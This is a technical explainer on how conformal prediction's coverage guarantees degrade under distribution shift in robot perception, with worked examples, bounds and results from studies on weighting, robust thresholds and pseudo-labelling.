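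Training for narrow intervals can also concentrate misses on rare inputs. Lei and Wasserman illustrate this with an input x and a true value y that are independent standard normal variables. Since x carries no information about y, the sensible 90% interval is ±1.64 for every x. But the smallest region that contains 90% of all pairs (x, y) is a disc of radius about 2.15. At x = 0, the disc spans y = ±2.15 and covers about 97% of y values. At x = 2, it spans only ±0.78 and covers about 56%, and beyond x = 2.15 it covers none. Average coverage is still exactly 90%. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) challenges the common practice of judging methods by coverage and interval length alone.

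Kumar and colleagues also tested learned scores on five image classification datasets. The learned scores gave smaller label sets than the fixed scores, but coverage was slightly below 90% on all five datasets and lowest on CIFAR-100, at 88.0%. One possible cause is that they set the threshold to a weighted average of five calibration scores instead of the k-th smallest score. Three of the five rank below the k-th and only one ranks above it. They state that this preserves the coverage guarantee, but the proof requires the k-th score itself. On average, the five scores rank about one place too low, which would lower coverage by about one percentage point with 99 calibration examples and a tenth of a point with 999. Kumar and colleagues do not report the size of their calibration sets, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall this explains. Learned scores also need labelled data, separate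 from the calibration set, to train the extra network.

The learned intervals were 33% wider for misclassified objects than for correct detections on COCO, and 14% wider on BDD100K. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that the margins widen when the detector is unreliable, but they do not report how often the wider intervals contained the true box. The network's 13 features all come from the detector's own output, so they provide little independent evidence of a mistake when the detector misplaces a box with high confidence.

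## How coverage falls when conditions change

If an engineer calibrates a robot by day and sends it out at night, the robot still returns prediction sets, but the proof of coverage no longer applies. The proof assumes that the new score s* is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, and this assumption fails at night. With 99 calibration scores and α = 0.1, the set misses the truth when s* is among the ten largest of the 100 scores. That should happen 10% of the time, but it happens more often if the network makes larger errors in the dark. The loss of coverage therefore depends only on how the scores change.

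Suppose the distance network's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the engineer has a large calibration set. The margin is then 16.4 cm for a 90% target and 25.8 cm for a 99% target. The table shows the coverage these margins give if the spread of the errors changes after calibration.

| Standard deviation in deployment | Coverage, 90% target | Coverage, 99% target |
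|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 cm (no change) | 90% | 99% |
| 12 cm | 83% | 97% |
| 15 cm | 73% | 91% |
| 20 cm | 59% | 80% |

When the spread doubles, the miss rate rises from 10% to 41% at the 90% coverage target and from 1% to 20% at the 99% target. The stricter target still gives better coverage, but its miss rate is twenty times what the engineer specified, compared with four times for the looser one.

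### A bound on the loss

Let F(q) be the probability that a score from calibration conditions is at most q, and G(q) the same probability in deployment. For a fixed threshold q, coverage in deployment is G(q), as *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. The total variation distance d_TV(F, G) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. "The score is at most q" is one such event, so

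G(q) ≥ F(q) − d_TV(F, G).

The threshold varies with the calibration set. Averaged over all calibration sets, F(q) is the coverage without any shift, which is at least 1 − α. Therefore

P(truth in the set) ≥ 1 − α − d_TV(F, G).

This step requires the new example to be independent of the calibration examples. Otherwise, the calibration set could carry information about the new score, and G(q) would no longer be the right probability.

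In the example, doubling the spread gives a total variation distance of 0.32. The bound is then 58%, just below the actual coverage of 59%. If the spread grows by 50%, the distance is 0.19, the bound is 71%, and the actual coverage is 73%.

The same argument applies to conformal risk control. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, its expected value rises by at most the total variation distance between the loss distributions before and after the shift.

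### Only larger scores do harm

Coverage falls only if more scores exceed the threshold than before, but total variation distance measures the size of a shift, not its direction. Halving the spread of the errors also gives a distance of 0.32, so the bound again allows coverage to fall to 58%, although coverage rises to 99.9%.

*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates a harmless shift. The standard deviation of the true value grows with the input x, from 1 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1. The calibration inputs are spread evenly over this range, while most of the test inputs lie towards x = 0, where prediction is easier. Intervals calibrated for 90% coverage extend 2.51 units each way and cover 94.6% of the test points. Recalibrating on the easier inputs brings coverage back to 90% and shrinks the intervals to 2.13 units each way. Even a harmless shift can therefore make a robot more cautious than necessary.

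An image can also change a great deal without changing its score. A computer can tell day images from night images almost perfectly, so the distance between the two sets of images is close to 1, and a coverage bound based on that distance would be useless. The distance between their scores may be much smaller. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) works with the distribution of scores because every type of shift affects coverage through that distribution. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the example of a robot that starts farther from obstacles than it did during data collection. If this leaves the distribution of its error states largely unchanged, coverage hardly changes either.

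The bound is more useful for explaining a loss of coverage than for predicting one, because estimating the distance between the calibration and deployment scores requires true labels from deployment. An engineer with enough labelled deployment images could recalibrate on them instead.

### Gradual drift

The derivation above assumes that all calibration examples come from the same conditions. If dust builds up on a camera lens over several months, each calibration image comes from slightly different conditions, and the latest ones are the most like the next image. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, allow for this by giving each calibration example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. They divide the weights by their sum plus one:

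w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

The threshold is the smallest score q for which the examples with scores up to q have normalized weights that add up to at least 1 − α. If no score qualifies, the threshold is infinite. Coverage then satisfies

P(truth in the set) ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(S, Sⁱ),

where S is the list of all n + 1 scores, including the new one, and Sⁱ is the same list after the new example has swapped places with calibration example i. If the examples are exchangeable, swapping two of them changes nothing, so every distance is zero and the weights cost no coverage. With all weights equal to 1, the formula bounds the loss for ordinary split conformal prediction.

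For independent examples, each of these distances is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of example i and the new example. This bound can be weaker than the simple one. If all the calibration examples come from one distribution and the spread then doubles, it allows a coverage loss of up to 0.54, compared with 0.32 from the simple bound.

The weighted bound is more useful when the calibration examples differ from one another. Barber and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no label whose probability of "yes" alternates between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε. A long sequence of such labels is easy to tell apart from any exchangeable sequence, so the distance between the whole sequences is close to 1. The weighted bound limits the loss of coverage to 4ε, or four percentage points for ε = 0.01.

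A common choice of weights is 0.99 for the latest example, 0.99² for the one before it, and so on. If conditions changed abruptly k examples ago, the loss of coverage is at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 37 percentage points after 100 examples and 5 points after 300. But these weights never add up to more than 99, so a target error rate below 1% gives an infinite threshold even with 10,000 calibration examples.

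Barber and colleagues tested these weights with full conformal prediction and a linear model. The target was 90%.

| Data | Equal weights | Weights that favour recent data |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, no shift | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Simulation, two abrupt changes | 83.5% | 88.4% |
| Simulation, gradual drift | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| Electricity transfers, in time order | 85.2% | 89.0% |
| Electricity transfers, shuffled | 89.9% | 90.8% |

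The electricity dataset covers transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. When all past data points had equal weight, coverage fell for a long period in the middle, when the transfers were noisier, and later recovered. Shuffling the data hid this drop almost completely, as a random split of a robot's recordings would.

Barber and colleagues stress that if the new data bear no resemblance to the old, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

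### What can change

The simplest kind of change is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and truth stays the same. It includes a changed mix of familiar scenes, as when the delivery robot moves to evening work. If the robot encounters snow for the first time, however, the calibration set contains no scores from similar scenes, so an engineer cannot use it to estimate how large the errors will be.

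In label shift, the class frequencies change but each class looks the same as before. With a single threshold and a 5% target, the error rates in Vovk's spam experiment were 3.6% for non-spam and 9.1% for spam. If spam made up 80% of the mail, the overall error rate would be 0.2 × 3.6% + 0.8 × 9.1% = 8.0%. A pedestrian detector has the same problem if it misses cyclists more often than walkers and the robot moves to a street with many cyclists.

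The relation between input and truth can also change, which statisticians call concept shift. Suppose the warehouse robot judges the distance to a pallet from its apparent size, and the warehouse switches to pallets that are 20% smaller but otherwise identical. A new pallet at 1.6 m looks the same as an old one at 2.0 m, so the network still reports 2.0 m. The 40 cm error is far outside the 15 cm margin. Nothing in the image reveals the change, so the engineer needs new distance measurements to find it.

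Replacing a sensor often causes both covariate shift and concept shift. A wider lens makes every pallet look smaller, so the network overestimates distances, as it would with smaller pallets. A new camera may also have more noise in dim light, which makes its images differ from the old camera's.

Moving from simulation to reality can change the light, textures and sensor noise at once. In Chenni and colleagues' work on spacecraft, calibrating on synthetic images reduced coverage by up to 24 percentage points at a 90% target. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) calibrates pose regions for several networks on 1,000 synthetic images, also at 90%, and calculates the factor by which each region would have to grow to restore 90% coverage on real images. The factor was near 1 on fresh synthetic images and ranged from 1.2 to 13 on real ones. The networks with the smallest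 regions needed the largest increases. For the other networks, a factor near 1 did not indicate good performance, because their rotation regions were too wide to be informative even on synthetic images.

The robot can also cause a shift itself, because its actions determine what its sensors see next.

### Correlated video frames

Calibration can be poor even when conditions stay the same, if the frames resemble each other. Suppose an engineer records 30 drives of 100 frames each, and every frame in a drive has the same score. The 3,000 frames then contain only 30 different scores.

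At a 90% target, the threshold is the 2,701st smallest of the 3,000 scores, which belongs to the drive with the 28th smallest score. If the drives are exchangeable, a new drive's score has a 28/31 (90.3%) chance of being at or below it, so average coverage still meets the target. But coverage varies between calibration sets as much as it would with 30 independent examples, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for 3,000 independent frames.

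At a 99% target, average coverage also falls short. The rule picks the 2,971st score, which belongs to the worst drive, and a new drive stays within that score with probability 30/31, or 96.8%. The miss rate is therefore about three times the intended 1%. A 99% target needs at least 99 independent examples, and thirty drives provide only 30, however many frames each contains.

The misses also occur in the same drives. In this example, the sets contain the truth in every frame of a new drive or in none, so 90% coverage means that about one drive in ten has no correct sets. A robot therefore gains nothing by checking several frames instead of one before it decides that the path is clear.

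Scores in real recordings vary within a drive, so the effective number of examples usually lies between the number of drives and the number of frames. The safest choice is one frame per drive. *REDACT* (2026) takes a similar approach for a legged robot that discards corrupted parts of its depth images. Its calibration set contains one randomly chosen frame from each of about 3,500 simulated episodes, which took about 15 minutes to simulate on one graphics card. *REDACT* still treats its thresholds as approximate, because discarding parts of the image changes what the robot observes afterwards.

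### Stale and fresh calibration at night and in fog

The term "test under distribution shift" is used for two different experiments. In the first, the engineer applies the old threshold to new conditions. This is stale calibration, and the coverage guarantee no longer holds. In the second, the engineer moves a trained network to a new place and recalibrates it there, so the guarantee holds but the shift leads to larger prediction sets. Ries and colleagues' experiment on CODA appears to be of the second kind. In the example with normal errors, doubling the spread reduces the coverage of the old 16.4 cm margin to 59%, while recalibrating gives a margin of 32.9 cm that covers 90%.

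In the unfinished preprint *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) compare the two cases for a driving detector. They take YOLOv8x as trained on COCO and calibrate only its confidence cut-off. They use the first step of SeqCRC with a stricter loss, under which a box counts only if it overlaps the object and has the right broad class. They cap the average fraction of objects missed per image at 20%. They test on BDD100K and on DAWN, a small collection of traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms.

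| Test images | Images used for calibration | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28% to 36% | – |
| BDD100K, night | The same night conditions | Within the 20% limit | 43 to 117 |
| DAWN, fog | All four conditions pooled | 25.1% | – |
| DAWN, each condition | The same condition | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |

The threshold calibrated on clear-day data did not hold at night, when the detector missed up to 1.8 times as many objects as the limit allows. If the threshold met its limit by day, the bound for conformal risk control implies that the day and night loss distributions differ by at least 0.08 to 0.16 in total variation distance.

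Recalibrating on night images brought the share of missed objects back within the limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms in every image. A planner could hardly act on so many. There are so many partly because the detector never finds some objects. Taylor and colleagues report that 11% to 18% of objects have no matching box even at the lowest cut-off they tried. A limit of 20% therefore lets the cut-off remove only another 2% to 9% of objects, and no cut-off could meet a limit of 10%.

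The DAWN result has a different cause. The pooled calibration set included fog, and the guarantee applied to the average over all four conditions. Fog images make up 256 of the 889 images, so the detector could miss 25% of objects in fog and stay within 20% overall if it missed no more than about 18% in the other conditions. Average guarantees have this weakness even without distribution shift, which occurs only when the car spends a whole day in fog. The miss rate in fog exceeded 20% in 98% of 200 random splits, but all the splits reused the same 256 images, so this percentage does not show how well the threshold would work on new fog images.

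Taylor and colleagues tried to choose the right threshold for each condition by estimating the weather from the camera image alone, but their estimators could not isolate fog.

Other evidence also suggests that night is the hardest condition. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares driving detectors that don't use conformal prediction in clear weather, in fog, in rain and at night, and finds their performance least stable at night.

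Before their weather tests, Taylor and colleagues reran the full SeqCRC method on COCO. Their boxes grew much less than the published ones, with a stretch of 1.24 instead of 4.54 in one setting. They suspect that the published code misplaces YOLO's boxes when it processes images of different sizes together. In a test on 600 images, processing them in groups of eight raised the stretch to 4.70. If they are right, YOLOv8's boxes were large in the published comparison with DETR mostly because of a software fault.

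### Corrupted photographs

Driving datasets differ in place, season and camera as well as weather, so it is hard to tell which of these caused a loss of coverage. ImageNet-C isolates one change at a time by applying 15 artificial corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a classification dataset with 1,000 classes. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026), a study of classes without calibration data, sets its thresholds on clean photographs and tests them on corrupted ones. The table gives the results for five corruptions. The last column, calculated by subtraction, shows how often the prediction set contained only wrong classes.

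| Corruption | Coverage, severity 3 | Coverage, severity 5 | Empty sets, severity 5 | Non-empty sets without the true class, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 84.1% | 74.6% | 10.3% | 15.1% |
| Elastic distortion | 70.6% | 26.4% | 16.4% | 57.2% |
| Fog | 62.9% | 36.0% | 26.4% | 37.6% |
| Defocus blur | 50.0% | 22.9% | 49.7% | 27.4% |
| Low contrast | 60.0% | 5.3% | 75.7% | 19.0% |

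Coverage fell by less than 10 percentage points between the two levels of brightness and by more than 50 between the two levels of contrast. An engineer who knows only that the images are worse therefore cannot tell how much coverage is left.

A set is empty when no class has enough probability to pass the threshold. The robot can recognize this failure, as it can with pose sets, and at the lowest contrast most failures were empty sets. Elastic distortion, which warps the shapes in the image, was more dangerous because more than half of the images received a non-empty set containing only wrong classes.

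*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that ordinary split conformal prediction also lost coverage under every corruption tested when it was calibrated on 1,000 clean photographs and tested on corrupted versions of the other 49,000.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. Training on very large collections of images and captions from the web might make them less sensitive to a change of conditions. Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested three of these models, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* All three are classifiers, so the results do not cover objects that a detector fails to find.

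Researchers calibrated for 90% coverage on half of the ImageNet validation photographs and used the same thresholds on four other datasets. Their main score, APS, adds up the model's probabilities for all classes at least as probable as the true one.

| Test images | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 86.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
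| Artistic and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 90.1% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 81.7% | 64.9% | 73.9% |

The choice of score affects how much coverage falls under a shift. With the APS score, coverage fell by only about four points on sketches, even though they look very different from photographs. APS helps because a less certain model spreads its probability over more classes, so the set needs more classes to reach the same threshold. CLIP's sets grew from 11.5 classes on photographs to 26.7 on sketches without recalibration. With the simpler score of one minus the softmax output, coverage was only 77% to 84% on sketches and 29% to 45% on ImageNet-A.

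Calibrating on harder data preserved coverage on easier data. Thresholds calibrated on the sketches gave about 93% coverage on the original photographs and 91% to 92% on the new ones. Sharma and Dutta caution that this holds only for the chain of datasets they tested. For a robot, it may be hard to know in advance which conditions are harder.

Coverage on sketches, which averaged 86%, also varied widely between classes. Between 10% and 12% of classes had less than 70% coverage, and in the worst class the sets never contained the right answer. With about 50 sketches per class, chance alone would put almost no class below 70%. The problem persisted in larger models. The most accurate one identified 73% of sketches correctly, compared with 48% for the smallest CLIP model, but 11% of its classes still had less than 70% coverage.

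Separate thresholds for each class worked only if they were fresh. The table compares the options for CLIP on the sketches.

| Thresholds | Average coverage | Coverage of the worst class | Classes per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, from photographs | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| One per class, from photographs | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| One per class, from sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Class thresholds calibrated on photographs produced larger prediction sets for sketches than thresholds calibrated on sketches, yet had lower coverage. The photograph thresholds were too low for about 55% of the classes and unnecessarily high for others. An engineer could not have predicted which classes would fail, because coverage and accuracy on the photographs were almost unrelated to coverage on the sketches. Identifying those classes requires labelled sketches of every class. With five or fewer per class, the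 thresholds are infinite, and even with 15 per class, coverage of the worst class reached only about 53%.

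## Correcting the threshold for a known or bounded shift

Labelling new images for every building or season takes time, so an engineer may prefer to correct an old threshold. Each correction requires some knowledge about the shift in place of the missing labels. If only the mix of inputs has changed, the engineer can give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. If the engineer knows only that the shift is small, they can raise the threshold enough to allow for every shift up to a chosen size. Unlabelled images from the new conditions can also help, but only under further assumptions.

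### Weighting the calibration scores

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduces a weighted version of conformal prediction for cases where the distribution of inputs changes but their relation to the true outputs does not. The weight w(x) of an input is its probability in deployment divided by its probability in calibration. For example, a kind of frame that is three times as common in deployment as in calibration has a weight of 3.

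The ordinary proof gives each of the n+1 examples the same chance, 1/(n+1), of being the new one. Under covariate shift, that chance is proportional to the example's weight. Calibration example i therefore gets the share

pᵢ = w(xᵢ)/(w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new input. The new input's own share goes to a score of infinity, because its real score is unknown. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares of all calibration examples up to that score add up to at least 1 − α. If the weights are exact, coverage is at least 1 − α.

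Suppose the distance network has five calibration frames and the target coverage is 60%, because so few frames can't support a much higher target. Dark frames are more common in deployment than in calibration, so they tend to have larger weights. The new frame has a weight of 1.

| Score | Weight | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.5 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 8 cm | 0.5 | 6.25% | 12.5% |
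| 12 cm | 2 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 15 cm | 1 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 30 cm | 3 | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| Infinity (new frame) | 1 | 12.5% | 100% |

Weighting raises the threshold from 15 cm, the fourth smallest score, to 30 cm, where the running total of the weights first reaches 60%. The threshold also depends on the new frame's weight. If that weight were 6, the calibration frames would hold only 7/13 of the total, or 54%, and the prediction set would contain every possible distance. This happens whenever the new frame's share of the total weight exceeds α.

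Unequal weights also make the calibration set less informative. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

n_eff = (w₁ + … + wₙ)²/(w₁² + … + wₙ²).

If the delivery robot's hard scenes rise from 5% to 50% of the total, each hard scene has a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10 and each easy one 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. If 50 of 1,000 calibration frames are hard, the effective sample size is about 190. Coverage therefore varies between calibration sets roughly as much as it would with 190 unweighted frames.

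Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with five input variables. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data. At a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted data, and weighting with the exact ratios raised coverage to 90.8%.

The exact ratios are rarely known, but an engineer can estimate them from unlabelled data. The engineer trains a classifier to tell deployment inputs from calibration inputs and uses p/(1−p) as the weight, where p is the estimated probability that an input comes from deployment. In the wing experiment, logistic regression and random forests both gave 91.0% coverage. The test was easy for logistic regression because the simulated shift had exactly the form it assumes. Random forests sometimes gave much longer intervals.

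### Why weights are difficult to use with images

A camera image has millions of values instead of five. A classifier can tell day from night almost perfectly, so its estimate of p is close to 0 or 1 for nearly every image, and the weights become extremely small or large. Suppose ten of 1,000 calibration images have a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 0.1. The effective sample size is about 12. A new image with a weight of 100 has 8.3% of the total weight, so the threshold is finite at a 90% target but not at 95%.

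Even in the wing experiment, random forests sometimes estimated p as exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues avoided this by keeping p between 0.01 and 0.99. Such limits keep the calculation stable, but the guarantee applies only to the exact weights.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, estimate weights for the trajectories of moving systems. They convert each trajectory into a vector of p numbers and measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training data and in the deployment data. The weight is the ratio of the training distance to the deployment distance, raised to the power p. A ratio of 1.5 gives a weight of 2.25 when p is 2 but about 3,300 when p is 20, so a small error in the distances can change the weight greatly when p is large. Wang and colleagues also limit the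 weights to a fixed range and track the effective sample size to see how much information the deployment data provide.

If a kind of scene is absent from the calibration conditions, its exact weight is infinite and the theorem does not apply. If those conditions include no snow, for example, a weighting method with good estimates would return every possible answer at the first snowfall, which is safe but useless. Capping the weights may make the prediction set finite, but no calibration scores from snowy scenes would support it.

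One remedy is to base the weights on the simple variable that caused the shift, which for a robot might be the light level or the type of building, instead of on the whole image. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the ratio for that variable is enough if only its distribution has changed and the inputs for each of its values look the same as before. The delivery example uses this shortcut, since it needs only the proportions of easy and hard scenes.

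Label shift allows a similar simplification. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, weight each calibration example by how much more or less common its class has become. A detector with ten classes needs ten ratios, which the engineer can estimate from unlabelled deployment data. The method assumes that each class looks the same as before, so it can correct for an increase in cyclists but not for cyclists at night.

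Weighting the inputs does not help if the relation between the image and the true value has changed. When the warehouse switches to smaller pallets that produce the same images as before, every weight is 1 and the margin stays at 15 cm.

### Allowing for the worst shift within a limit

If the engineer cannot describe the shift, they can instead set a limit on its size and choose a threshold that works for every distribution within that limit. A shift of size ρ in total variation distance lowers coverage by at most ρ, so the engineer can run split conformal prediction at an error rate of α − ρ and still have coverage of at least 1 − α after the shift. With α = 0.1 and a limit of 0.05, the threshold rises from roughly the 90% quantile of the calibration scores to the 95% quantile.

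The table shows the effect on the distance network at a 90% target, assuming its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm.

| Limit on the shift (ρ) | Quantile of the scores | Margin | Smallest usable calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 16.4 cm | 9 |
| 0.02 | 92% | 17.5 cm | 12 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 19.6 cm | 19 |
| 0.08 | 98% | 23.3 cm | 49 |
| 0.09 | 99% | 25.8 cm | 99 |
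| 0.10 or more | – | Unbounded | None |

The margin becomes unbounded when ρ reaches α, because a shift of that size could move a fraction α of the scores arbitrarily far. This happens at ρ = 0.1 for a 90% coverage target and at ρ = 0.01 for a 99% target.

Realistic shifts can easily exceed these limits. If the standard deviation of the errors grows from 10 to 12 cm, the total variation distance is about 0.09. The worst-case margin is then 25.8 cm, although 19.7 cm would be enough. If the standard deviation grows to 15 cm, the distance is 0.19, so the worst-case margin is unbounded, although 24.7 cm would be enough.

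Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use a measure that treats small and large changes separately. It allows every score to move by up to ε and a fraction ρ of the scores to move anywhere. They prove that the worst-case threshold is

(the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the old scores) + ε,

and that the worst-case coverage of a threshold q is F(q − ε) − ρ, where F(q) is the share of old scores up to q. With ε = 0, this is the total variation result.

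This measure can account for the growth from 10 to 15 cm. Each error becomes 1.5 times as large, so 95% of the scores move by at most 9.8 cm. With ε = 9.8 cm and ρ = 0.05, the margin is 19.6 + 9.8 = 29.4 cm, which is wider than necessary but finite.

An earlier method by Maxime Cauchois and colleagues limits the shift with an f-divergence, a type of distance based on the ratio of two probabilities. Aolaritei and colleagues point out that this limit excludes any distribution that gives positive probability to error sizes that were impossible in calibration. Their own measure can describe such a shift.

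All these guarantees depend on the limit on the shift, which the engineer must supply without labels from the new conditions. An engineer could measure the shifts between past sites and use the largest, but this assumes that the next site is no more unusual than the earlier ones. Limits on changes to the images are also hard to use. If the score changes by at most k times as much as the image, then an image change of at most ε changes the score by at most kε, but k may be very large for a neural network.

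### Generating scores for a new environment

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the limit it needs by first creating calibration scores that resemble those in the new environment. The paper applies this method to a simulated vehicle that shares a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The scores measure errors in predicting the obstacles' future positions, so the study does not test detection errors.

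Their method has four steps.

1. Measure a quantity that describes the environment, such as traffic density or visibility. In the experiment, it is the obstacles' average sideways speed during a short observation period.
2. Feed this quantity to a diffusion model, a network that generates samples by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The model generates synthetic prediction errors for that environment.
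3. Calculate a threshold from the synthetic errors, and increase it to allow for differences between synthetic and real errors.
4. Plan a path that stays clear of every position in the resulting prediction regions, then repeat the planning at the next time step. This type of planning is called model predictive control.

Each prediction error is divided by a typical value, and the score for a run is the largest of these scaled errors across all obstacles, times and prediction horizons. A single threshold therefore covers the whole run, as Yang and Pavone's worst-keypoint score covers all keypoints. If the regions are valid and the planner finds a feasible path at every step, the vehicle keeps a safe distance throughout the run with at least the chosen probability.

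The extra margin in the third step still requires a limit on the shift. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that this limit can't be known without prior knowledge. They suggest estimating it from a few trajectories recorded in the new environment, or from the diffusion model's error on held-out data. If they have no data from the new environment, they pool data from the most similar known environments.

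In the experiment, the margin assumes that no score moves by more than the limit. But the formula based on the diffusion model's error bounds the root-mean-square movement, not the largest. If 1% of scores move by 10 units and the rest stay still, the root-mean-square movement is 1 but the largest is 10, so it is unclear whether the safety guarantee holds for the version that uses this formula.

Rahaman and colleagues tested the method in ten environments with progressively larger shifts. They trained the diffusion model on five of them and treated the other five as unseen. The target coverage was 90%. The table summarizes the results for runs in which the vehicle planned its whole path at the start.

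| Source of the threshold | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed data from the original environment | Frequent safety violations |
| Synthetic scores, no extra margin | Some safety violations |
| Synthetic scores, margin estimated from test data | Nearly always safe, coverage target met |
| Synthetic scores, margin from the diffusion model's error | Nearly always safe, coverage target met |

Replanning at every step reduced collisions even when coverage was poor, because the vehicle could react as the obstacles moved. A low collision rate is therefore weak evidence that the prediction regions are valid.

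Four of the five unseen environments lay between environments used for training, so the test mostly shows that the model can interpolate. It provides little evidence of how a robot would perform in conditions outside the training range, such as its first snow.

Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step. With 500 to 1,000 synthetic scores, the total time stayed below half a second, which Rahaman and colleagues consider fast enough for real-time use. However, the simulator's time step was 125 milliseconds, so a computation close to half a second would last about four steps.

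### Using the classifier's own answers as labels

A robot with unlabelled images from the new environment can calibrate on them by using its classifier's answers as pseudo-labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* shows why this usually gives a threshold that is too low. The paper's nonconformity score is low when the classifier prefers a class to all the others. The classifier's top answer therefore always has the lowest score, so a pseudo-label never has a higher score than the true label. Unless classes tie, the resulting prediction sets contain at most one class, and coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy.

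The paper proves that coverage is at least 1 − α minus two terms. The first is the classifier's loss on the old data, which is at least its error rate on that data. The second grows with the size of the shift and with the classifier's sensitivity to changes in the image. The proof assumes class frequencies stay the same and the images of each class change by a limited amount.

To raise the threshold, the paper replaces the pseudo-label with a random class whenever the classifier is uncertain. It uses labelled images from the old conditions to decide what counts as uncertain. The table gives some results for an 80% coverage target on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR), after a change of appearance and added noise. The last two columns show the average number of classes per prediction set.

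| Images | Old threshold | Pseudo-labels | Some labels random | Real labels | Classes, some random | Classes, real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, mild noise | 72% | 78% | 90% | 80% | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Digits, strong noise | 24% | 33% | 53% | 80% | 2.27 | 5.52 |
| 10 classes, mild noise | 76% | 70% | 90% | 80% | 1.46 | 1.02 |
| 10 classes, strong noise | 30% | 29% | 78% | 80% | 4.84 | 5.06 |
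| 100 classes, mild noise | 75% | 42% | 93% | 80% | 15.23 | 5.76 |
| 100 classes, strong noise | 56% | 26% | 86% | 80% | 24.56 | 17.05 |

On the photographs, plain pseudo-labels gave even lower coverage than the old threshold. Adding random labels raised coverage in every case, but coverage still ranged from 53% to 93%. An engineer without real labels could not have known whether the sets were too small, as for the noisiest digits, or almost three times as large as necessary, as for the 100-class photographs with mild noise.

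### What unlabelled images cannot reveal

Podkopaev and Ramdas call it "hopeless" to reason about uncertainty in new conditions without any information about the type of shift. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a precise version of this limit for methods that aim to cover every class at the target rate. The limit holds even when these methods have unlimited labelled data from the old conditions and unlimited unlabelled data from the new ones.

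Suppose a robot on a new street sees many dim silhouettes that its classifier does not recognize as cyclists. They might all be something else, or they might all be cyclists and make up half of the cyclists on the street. The images are the same in both cases, so a method without labels returns the same prediction sets. To cover 90% of cyclists in the second case, it must include "cyclist" in the sets for at least 80% of the silhouettes, even if it covers every clearly visible cyclist. In the first case, all those extra labels are unnecessary. Collecting more unlabeled images does not help, because they would also be the same in both cases.

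Without labels, a method can therefore cover every class only by making the sets larger than necessary in some worlds. The result still allows useful guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or a limit on the size of the shift, because these assumptions exclude some of the possible worlds. However, the robot's unlabelled images are not enough to confirm that the right ones have been excluded.

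Han and colleagues also tested per-class thresholds calibrated on old data, with a coverage target of 90%. When a classifier of 60 human actions was tested on new people, per-class thresholds raised coverage of the worst class from 70% to 77%. When the actions came from a different dataset and sensor, average coverage was about 50% and the worst class was almost never covered, with or without per-class thresholds. When a classifier was moved from sketches to photographs, per-class thresholds raised coverage of the worst class but reduced average coverage of the weakest tenth of classes from 87% to 78%. These outcomes could not be predicted from the old thresholds alone.

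### How many new labels are enough

For average coverage, labelling about 100 randomly chosen images from the new conditions may be enough, since ordinary split conformal prediction calibrated on them usually comes within a few points of a 90% target. If that much labelling is feasible, it is probably easier than estimating weights for images, and it requires no assumption about how the new conditions differ from the old ones.

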